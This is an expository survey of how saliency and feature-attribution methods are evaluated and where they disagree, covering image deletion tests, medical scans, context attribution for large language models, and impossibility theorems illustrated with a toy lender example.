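In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with pixels removed look unfamiliar to it. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they retrained the network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original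 drop came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

Their remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) ranks the pixels of every training and test image by a saliency method, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch. A better method should make the new network's accuracy fall further. They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under a deliberately wrong ranking that put those four last, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to be removed.

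Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 variants of saliency methods on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than removing pixels at random, and the first three did no better than an edge detector either. Two methods related to SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

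The retrained network differs from the one the map describes, which matters when features overlap. In the earlier lender example, the data repeat savings in a second currency, and the model ignores that copy. If the tester deletes the column the model does use and retrains, the new model can switch to the copy and lose no accuracy, so a correct attribution looks worthless. Neighbouring pixels overlap similarly. Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem and test several levels of removal, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows once all the copies are gone.

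Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a more damaging objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred saliency maps before running the ROAR test. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map describe the network more accurately. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. This count doesn't reflect the size of the changes, some of which were small.

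The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, choosing the pixels without using the network. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered holes are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird. Blurring a map makes its top pixels clump together. The shape of the deleted area may explain part of the success of the two SmoothGrad relatives, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that they tended to remove whole objects.

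An artificial example from Song and colleagues shows that a method can score well without reflecting what the network uses. Images have two pixels, and the correct label depends only on the first. Some networks rely on the first pixel and some on the second, and a faithful method identifies the pixel each network relies on. A procedure that always picks the first pixel gives no information about any particular network, but it scores better because deleting the first pixel always removes the information about the label.

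The shape of the deleted area can also push scores the other way. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the outline of the deleted pixels can reveal the class. If a map covers a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the retrained network can learn to recognise. A variant of the test called ROAD fills in the deleted pixels to reduce this leak. However, Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

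### Medical images

In medicine, testers can compare a map with the area of a scan that a specialist has marked as diseased. One measure, the pointing game, counts how often the map's brightest pixel falls inside the marked area. Others measure the overlap between the highlighted and marked areas. Developers of general methods also use such measures. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the pointing game and two overlap measures on ImageNet alongside its ROAD scores.

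The results for medical images are mixed. The survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) reports that maps for a network that diagnosed glaucoma from eye photographs were informative but differed significantly from eye specialists' annotations. On chest X-rays, common methods such as Grad-CAM often failed tests of reproducibility and of sensitivity to the network's weights. In a study of collapsed lungs, maps based on a network's attention weights marked the abnormal area better than Grad-CAM did, and doctors rated them more highly.

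Agreement with a specialist is ambiguous, however. If a network diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the label and score zero, while a method that always highlighted the lungs would score well and hide the fault. Poor overlap could mean that the map is wrong, that the network is wrong, or that the network found useful evidence outside the marked area. Sundararajan and colleagues give a harmless example of the third case, where their map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf under the butterfly.

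Researchers therefore add deletion tests. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how these tests behave on breast MRI scans. Their network, a vision transformer, classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and attention weights set how much each patch draws on the others. They compared seven saliency methods on 116 test scans, deleting the patches each method ranked highest in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed shade, and the fourth, attention masking, stopped the network from using the patch.

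| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The numbers are the network's average confidence as the patches are removed, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is Grad-CAM without the averaging in its first step.

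With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The black used was darker than anything in the test scans, and it quickly reduced the network's confidence whichever patches it covered. A hospital that tested only with black patches might conclude that none of the methods works. The order of the top two methods also changed with the type of deletion, but their scores were too close for that to mean much.

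The type of deletion mattered less when Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. The trends in their results stayed the same whether they used black pixels, blurring or random noise. The results may differ partly because the black in the MRI study lay far outside the normal range.

Poolpol and colleagues identify a second pitfall, which is that comparing Grad-CAM directly with a map of attention weights favours Grad-CAM. The test measures confidence in one class, and Grad-CAM explains the score for one class, such as malignant, whereas a map of attention weights is the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. Two purely attention-based methods scored about 0.41. Grad-CAM's advantage over them therefore came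 from using a separate map for each class.

The study covers one network and one task, and the network was right only 57% of the time. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a faithful map should describe a poor network as accurately as a good one, but the ranking of methods may not hold for better networks. The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their deletion scores. On a malignant scan, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, although their scores differed widely.

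### Where, but not what

All these tests check whether the map highlights the pixels the network used, and only those. But a map can highlight the right location and still mislead the user about what the network detected there. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a highlighted beak. The network may have learned to recognise beaks, or it may respond to any bright area, and the heat map would be the same.

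A deletion test can't show whether the network is using the beak's shape, colour or brightness, because covering the beak removes all three and the network's confidence falls in each case. The difference matters on new images, since a detector of bright areas will also respond to a street lamp. A user could identify the property by changing one at a time, for instance by darkening the beak without altering its shape, but the explanation would then come from the experiment, with the map only suggesting which part of the image to change.

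It can also be unclear which question a saliency map answers. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not Shih-tzu?" and from the broader "why dog?". Fur texture may help separate a husky from a Shih-tzu but do little to separate a dog from a cat. Most methods explain the score for a single class, and users who have a particular alternative in mind may misread the map as a comparison with that alternative. To compare two classes with the plain gradient, one can take the gradient of the difference between their scores, which shows the pixels that favour one class over the other. Elisha and colleagues propose tests for such comparisons, which track the gap between the two classes' probabilities as the highlighted pixels are removed.

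Concept bottleneck models change the network so that it shows what it detected in an image, which a saliency map leaves out. They first predict concepts named by people, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and then base the diagnosis on those predictions. A doctor can read the concepts and correct them. The original version needs people to label the concepts in a large number of training images, though later versions use language models or add the concepts to an existing network. Nguyen and colleagues also cite evidence that these models can use shortcuts in the data that bypass the intended meaning of the concepts, in which case a predicted concept would be no more reliable than a highlighted region on a saliency map.

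## Attribution for large language models

The methods that score pixels in an image can also score words in a text. They work almost unchanged for a classifier that labels a film review positive or negative, because the output is still a single number. A large language model's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than a single number, and each token depends on the prompt and on all the tokens generated before it. The user therefore has to decide what counts as a feature and what counts as the output before computing an attribution.

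### Features and outputs

Suppose a bank employee gives a model twenty pages of lending policy and asks whether an applicant needs a guarantor. The features could be the tokens, sentences or pages of the policy. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls such parts of the context "sources" and mostly uses sentences. Tokens would show more precisely which text influenced the answer, but twenty pages contain thousands of them.

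The output is usually the probability of the response the model originally wrote. The software pairs an altered prompt with that response and records the probability the model gives to each token, so it doesn't need to generate new text. The probability of the whole response is the product of these numbers. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token response has a probability of only about 0.00003, so most methods work with logarithms. The same calculation works for one sentence of the response, given the text before it.

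This target, the probability of the original response, depends on wording as well as content. It falls if removing a page makes the model give the same answer in different words. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) therefore prefer to test whether the model still answers correctly.

Text with missing words is unfamiliar to a language model, much as a photograph with grey holes is to an image classifier. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that the model's output on such text may reveal little about how it processed the original. Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text, but a later phrase such as "this rule" may then refer to nothing.

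### ContextCite

ContextCite is close to LIME with sentences as features, but it has no kernel that favours copies near the original.

1. Split the context into d sources.
2. Make random copies of the context, keeping each source with probability ½.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the probability p of the original response.
4. Convert each p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
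5. Fit a lasso that predicts these values from the sources present, and report its coefficients as the scores.

Suppose a lender's assistant states an applicant's income, which appears in both her payslip and her tax return. The statement has a probability of 0.9 if at least one document is present and 0.1 if neither is, or 2.2 and −2.2 after the conversion. Leave-one-out, a simpler method that deletes one document at a time, gives both a score of zero because the remaining document keeps the probability at 0.9. ContextCite compares averages over many copies. The value is always 2.2 when the payslip is present. When it is absent, the value is 2.2 in half the copies and −2.2 in the other half, so the average is 0. The payslip therefore scores 2.2, as does the tax return, before the lasso shrinks both scores a little.

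The lasso reduces the number of model runs needed because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences.

The ContextCite paper tests the method on two small models and three data sets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. One test removed the top-ranked sources and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and semantic similarity. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Both tests delete sources, which is also how ContextCite learns its scores, so they favour it over methods that don't use deletions.

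### Words that matter together

A linear surrogate gives each source one score and adds the scores, so it can't represent an effect that depends on a combination of sources. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, although the praise comes from the two words together.

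SPEX fits a surrogate with a term for each important group of features:

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|T ∩ S|

Here S is the set of features left in the input, T is a group of features, and F(T) is the group's strength. Each strength is added if an even number of the group's features remain and subtracted if the number is odd. For the toy lender with a baseline of zero, the score is 6 when both income and savings are present and 0 otherwise. The strengths are 1.5 for the empty group, −1.5 for income, −1.5 for savings and 1.5 for the pair. With both features present, the sum is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6. With income alone, it is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

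We can calculate Shapley values from these strengths without running the model again. Each group T with an odd number of features contributes −2F(T), split equally among its members, and groups with an even number contribute nothing. Income and savings get 3 each, as in the earlier calculation.

A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of words, too many to test separately. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter. It chooses which words to mask with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, and identifies the important groups from the pattern of the model's outputs. Kang and colleagues used it on about 1,000 features, while earlier methods for interactions handled about 20. It reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score features singly. SPEX works well when a few groups dominate, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge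 that it can fail when they don't.

It also needs about 20,000 model runs to explain 100 features, which would take five and a half hours at one second per run, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025). Their method, *ProxySPEX*, needs fewer runs because it uses a pattern they found in language models, where if a group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from an important group were also important. Boosted trees learn such nested patterns well. ProxySPEX therefore masks random subsets of the input, trains boosted trees to predict the language model's output, and extracts the group strengths from the trees. About 200 terms were enough in their tests.

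| Method | Model runs for 100 features |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |
| ProxySPEX | about 1,300 to 5,300 |
| SPEX | about 20,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 10³⁰ |

The ranges for ContextCite and ProxySPEX are the settings their developers tested. Users can also reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists methods that reuse stored computations, test large blocks of text before smaller ones, or substitute a smaller model.

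ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso on average. Faithfulness measures how well the surrogate predicts the output when about half the features, chosen at random, are missing, which rarely happens in ordinary use. SHAP did worse on this measure than predicting the average output every time. This result is less serious than it sounds, because Shapley weighting gives very little weight to texts with about half their features missing.

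Kang and colleagues also compared the groups with sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question, and SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than rival methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators listed the relevant text but did not record which parts had to be combined. The comparison is therefore better evidence that SPEX finds the right sentences than that it finds the right interactions between them.

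### Passing relevance back through the model

Users with access to the model's internals can apply saliency methods to text as well. *AttnLRP*, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It explains the model's score for one output token, using a separate rule for each kind of operation in the network.

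- In a weighted sum, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 and the sum has a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.
- A function with one input and one output passes its relevance back unchanged.
- A product splits its relevance equally among the factors. For the toy lender, income and savings get 3 each.
- The softmax, which turns raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1, needs an approximation. It returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the rule assigns some relevance to a constant instead of to any token.

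AttnLRP takes roughly one forward and one backward pass regardless of prompt length, whereas deleting tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each. Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness on Llama 2 by removing the most relevant tokens first, then the least relevant first, and measuring the difference in their effects on the output. For predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.9, a combination of attention weights and gradients 9.8, Integrated Gradients 4.1, and gradient times input 0.2, which is barely better than a random ranking.

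Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can split relevance equally between the two factors of a product, but the scores can then depend on how the network groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the last input gets half the relevance and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. The ranking of the first and last inputs reverses, although the function is the same. In both cases, leave-one-out gives each input 24, and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each 8.

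You et al. also compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed and sends relevance only through the content they weight. Which method looks more faithful depends on the test. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on two sets of film reviews, but AttnLRP does better on tests that delete or insert many tokens.

### Recent comparisons

Huang and Chan found a flaw in a popular test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps three times as many words as one whose scores average 0.2, so the output changes less even if the method ranks the words no better. They corrected this by raising the scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. After the correction, their own gradient method did well at finding words whose removal changes the output, but no method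 was consistently best at finding words that are enough on their own to preserve it. The corrected test still blanks out whole words, so the inputs may be as unfamiliar to the model as before.

When a model writes out intermediate steps, attributing the answer directly to the prompt can miss the prompt's indirect influence through those steps. Suppose a model reads that an applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 3, writes "the score is 6", and then approves her because 6 is above the cut-off. The approval depends on the 6, which the model wrote, and the 6 depends on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through such steps. On two sets of questions, this improved all five underlying attribution methods in each of 40 tests, by 11% on average.

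*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates signed scores that add up to the change in the response's log-probability caused by masking the context. On one attention-based model, it did best in most deletion tests. When locating a fact hidden in a long text, it recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace, an earlier method. Like most of these results, the figures come from the method's own developers.

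There is less evidence on stability. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) found that KernelSHAP attributions varied noticeably between runs while Integrated Gradients stayed fairly steady, but gave no figures. The study also used a small sentiment classifier, which does not generate text. Trinh and colleagues measured a different kind of stability by comparing how each method ranked the passages before and after the model was trained further. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43 on Llama 3 8B.

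### Checking an answer against its sources

The change in rankings can be explained by what the model learned in training. If the model already knows a fact, deleting the passage that states it may not affect the answer. The model's memory then acts like the tax return in the earlier example, except that nobody can delete it, so even ContextCite gives the passage a score near zero. Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because the passage still supports the answer, but the scores correctly measure the effect of deleting the text. Readers may still take a low score to mean that the passage is irrelevant, and Trinh and colleagues found that the scores could not reliably distinguish irrelevant passages from those that state facts the model already knows.

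Conversely, a sentence can score high without supporting the answer. Suppose the lending policy requires a guarantor for applicants under 21, but the model misreads it and demands one from everybody over 21. Attribution may correctly identify the sentence that led to the answer, even though that sentence contradicts it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. Ordinary citations are meant to show support, but attribution only identifies the sentence to check, so the employee must still read it to see whether it supports the answer.

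Attribution is useful even when the answer is wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take control of the response. It ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. Some sentence ranks first even when there is no attack, so a high rank is a reason to inspect a sentence but doesn't prove an attack. They also found that a model was better at judging the accuracy of its own answers when it was given only the top-ranked sources instead of the whole context.

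Attribution is less reliable for finding out why a model failed. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small models on four benchmarks and asked why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one. Only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark had a clear pair of tokens to compare. Among these, the scores of the input tokens revealed a likely cause for most failures in instruction-following, coding and multi-step tasks, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one case, a model used a comma despite an instruction not to, and the word "commas" in the prompt had hardly counted against using one. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was typically enough to reverse a wrong preference, which is stronger evidence for the attributions than the researchers' own reading of the heat maps.

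Attribution can identify which words influenced a model's answer without showing how the model used them. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time, and SPEX attributed this partly to the combination of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model had over-learned the original puzzle. The attribution is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. Rewording the puzzle without those words would be a better test.

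A model can write out its reasoning, but Kang and colleagues point out that this text is just more output, with the same limitations as the answer. Attribution instead measures how the output depends on the input. Researchers can go further by analyzing the model's internals to test how the computation works. Achtibat and colleagues found one neuron that responded to text about cold places and another linked to sweets. When they switched off the first and amplified the second, the model placed polar bears in a candy store instead of the Arctic. Such analysis is harder to apply to everyday failures. According to Tan and colleagues, one common approach requires an extra network trained for each language model, heavy computation and expert interpretation, and it usually works only on short prompts.

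## Why methods disagree, and what no attribution can show

The toy lender multiplies income by savings, so an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 3 gets a score of 6. Even for this simple formula, gradients, LIME and Shapley values give five different pairs of numbers for that applicant. The table assumes that income and savings are independent and that each averages 1 across applicants.

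| Method | Income | Savings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | How fast does her score rise with a little more of each? |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 3 | 2 | The same |
| LIME, width 1 | 2 | 1.5 | How fast would it rise for someone halfway between her and the average applicant? |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 1 | 1 | What are the slopes of the best flat fit to all applicants? |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | How do the 6 points between her and someone with nothing divide? |
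| Shapley, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | How do the 5 points between her and the average applicant divide? |

Each row is correct for its own question. If her income rises by 0.1, her score becomes 2.1 × 3 = 6.3, a rise of 0.3, or 3 per unit of income, as in the first row. The last row adds up to 5, her lead over the average applicant. The rows conflict only if someone reads them all as answers to "which feature mattered more?".

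Much of this conflict comes from comparing slopes with contributions. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's distance from the average (1 unit for income and 2 for savings) gives contributions of 3 for income and 4 for savings with the gradient and the narrow kernel, 2 and 3 with the kernel of width 1, and 1 and 2 with the wide kernel. Savings then rank first in every row except the one with a baseline of zero. The sizes still differ, with the pairs adding up to 7, 5 and 3, while her actual lead is 5.

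### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one said the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

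The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the features in the same position on both lists, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those with the same position and sign. The last two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement (the share of pairs in the same order), compare any set of features the user chooses. For the toy lender, the gradient (3, 2) and the Shapley values (2, 3) have perfect feature and sign agreement when k is 2, but a rank agreement of 0 and a rank correlation of −1.

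Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four data sets: 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,000 German loan applicants, a collection of news sentences, and ImageNet photographs. They used either enough samples for the estimates to settle or far more than earlier work recommended, so random noise is unlikely to explain much of what they found.

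For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed poorly. Fourteen of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. On news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked super-pixels similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Retraining the model can also flip the ranking of correlated features even if the method stays the same, an effect Caraker and colleagues studied.

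Some of the measures are hard to interpret without a reference point. The COMPAS data have seven features and the study compared the top five, so two random lists would share 71% of their features on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 is therefore no better than chance. Rank agreement, in contrast, can exaggerate disagreement. If one method puts an extra word at the top and otherwise keeps the other method's order, every shared word moves down one place and rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried measures that give credit for near matches, and found slightly less disagreement.

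In a second study, 25 participants (12 of them from the interviews) saw five pairs of COMPAS explanations that the researchers had chosen because they conflicted. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time when each was on offer. In about a third of cases they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published, and in another third they said the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong.

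Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% for participants who used ad hoc rules or were unsure refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains the pattern of agreement mathematically. It shows that eight common methods all fit a linear surrogate g to the model f around a case x. Each method chooses g to minimise a loss, which measures the mismatch between f and g, averaged over altered copies of x. The methods differ in how they make the copies and in what the loss compares.

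| Method | Copies of the case | Loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add very small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Add random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Add random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Multiply by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Set random features to zero, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
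| KernelSHAP | Set random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Single out one feature at a time | Outputs |

C-LIME is the version of LIME that centres continuous copies on the case. It gives the same result as SmoothGrad when its loss is the squared difference between slopes, because the best single slope is then the average slope over the copies. SmoothGrad becomes the gradient as its noise shrinks, and Integrated Gradients becomes gradient times input as its range of factors narrows. These are the two pairs that agreed in the COMPAS experiment.

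The first three methods also use surrogates whose inputs are the features themselves, whereas the surrogates in the other five take scaling factors or on-off switches. The coefficient on a switch measures the effect of turning on the whole feature. If the toy lender added income and savings instead of multiplying them, the first three methods would give 1 and 1, and the other five would give 2 and 3.

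Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If the best linear approximation to the model over all possible inputs has a largest error of d, then any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error of at least d somewhere in another. If the model is itself linear, d is zero, and the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that is accurate everywhere. For the toy lender, the narrow-kernel surrogate, 3 × income + 2 × savings − 6, is exact for the applicant but gives the average applicant −1 instead of 1. The wide-kernel surrogate, income + savings − 1, is exact for the average applicant but gives this applicant 4 instead of 6.

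The theorem implies that the choice of test largely determines which method does best. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy, then altered the features that each method rated least important. If a method is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set those features to zero, the five methods based on scaling or switching did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

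One proposed rule for choosing among methods is that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's own coefficients. The rule favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for yes-or-no features. No method in the table passes for features with several separate values, such as a number of children. The rule is sensible for someone who wants slopes, but it rejects methods that return contributions, which an applicant comparing herself with the average may well want. The user must still decide which neighbourhood matters, and the rule does not cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, which are not local approximations in this sense.

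### When attributions do no better than guessing

Shapley values owe much of their appeal to their axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two such axioms make a method unreliable for some of the questions people use it to answer. The axioms are:

- Completeness (Shapley's efficiency axiom): the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average over the baseline.
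- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy both. (Conditional Shapley values satisfy only the first, since they can credit savings when the lender uses income alone.)

Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone, and the baseline applicant has an income of 1. The first lender's score equals income. The second lender's score rises from 1 to 2.5 as income goes from 1 to 1.5, then falls by 1 for each further unit. An applicant with an income of 2 scores 2 with both lenders, and the baseline applicant scores 1 with both. By completeness, income gets an attribution of 2 − 1 = 1 in both cases. Yet a small raise would increase the first applicant's score with the first lender and reduce it with the second.

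Two lenders can also treat everyone with an income near the applicant's identically and still get different attributions. For example, a third lender might match the first for all incomes above 1.5 but give the baseline applicant a score of 3, which makes the attribution 2 − 3 = −1.

The theorem generalises this example. Consider any rule that reads an attribution and says whether more income would raise or lower the score. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right over all the models in which the score falls, and its specificity is its lowest probability of being right over all the models in which the score rises. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

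specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so no rule can beat guessing on this standard. The proof needs only a pair of models like the first two lenders, whose attributions are identical. Any rule must output "rises" with the same probability p for both, so it is right with probability p about the first lender and 1 − p about the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a feature with no effect gets zero and income gets the whole difference.

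The result requires a class of models that includes such pairs, so the class must contain functions that behave in any specified way near the case and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't. Boosted trees don't strictly meet it, because their outputs change in steps, though deep trees can closely approximate such functions.

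The theorem applies to questions about what the model would do if a feature of this case changed. One is whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better score, which is called recourse. Another is whether the output responds at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival. This inference is invalid in general. The theorem does not invalidate Shapley's division of the 5-point difference between an applicant's score and the average.

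The gradient satisfies linearity but not completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It does better on small changes because it is +1 for the first lender and −1 for the second, which distinguishes them. It fails for larger changes because, with the second lender, lowering the applicant's income raises the score only until income reaches 1.5, and lowering it further reduces the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changes of interest. Suppose a lender's score can change by at most 1 point per unit of income, and an auditor wants to detect any change of at least 0.1 points as income rises by up to 1 unit. Their formula for the probability of missing such a change with n random queries is

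(1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change that matters (0.1), L the steepest possible slope (1) and δ the range (1). Twenty queries miss it with a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and the test never raises a false alarm.

The number of queries a direct test needs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect an effect more than 90% of the time. That is a lot, but their own KernelSHAP calculations combined 500 subsets with 100 background cases, which could take 50,000 queries for one explanation. Each direct test also covers only one question, so an auditor with five questions needs five tests.

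### When an explanation carries information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader theory based on what the recipient of an explanation already knows. She knows that the model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of splits. She also knows the score the model gave her, which rules out every model that would have given her a different one. An explanation is informative if it makes the set of remaining models strictly less complex.

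Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. To calculate it, we draw n people at random, label each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the model in the set whose outputs best match the labels. That model's score is the average of label times output, and the complexity is the expected score over many draws. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set containing a single model has a complexity of 0.

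An explanation can be faithful and still fail this standard. One that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing new. An edge detector, whose pictures resemble some saliency maps, also fails because its output doesn't depend on the model. An explanation must rule out more than a few models. The gradient of a decision tree is zero except exactly at a split, so a zero gradient excludes only the trees that split at the applicant's exact income or savings. The remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as before.

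If a model is linear, the score and gradient for one applicant determine the whole formula. But if the lender's formula may also contain tiny, steep ripples that never change a score by more than a hundredth of a point, the gradient may reflect only the ripple at the applicant's inputs and give no information about the overall trend.

The same argument applies to the class of all differentiable functions. Take a function that fits the random labels of n people as well as possible. We can change it in a tiny region around the applicant to give it any gradient there, without changing its output for the n people. Learning the gradient therefore doesn't reduce how well the class can fit random labels. A limit on how fast the gradient can change prevents this, though a limit on steepness does not. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a prediction based on it is off by at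 most βr²/2 at distance r. For the toy lender, β is 1, so the gradient predicts the score of anyone within 0.1 of the applicant to within 0.005.

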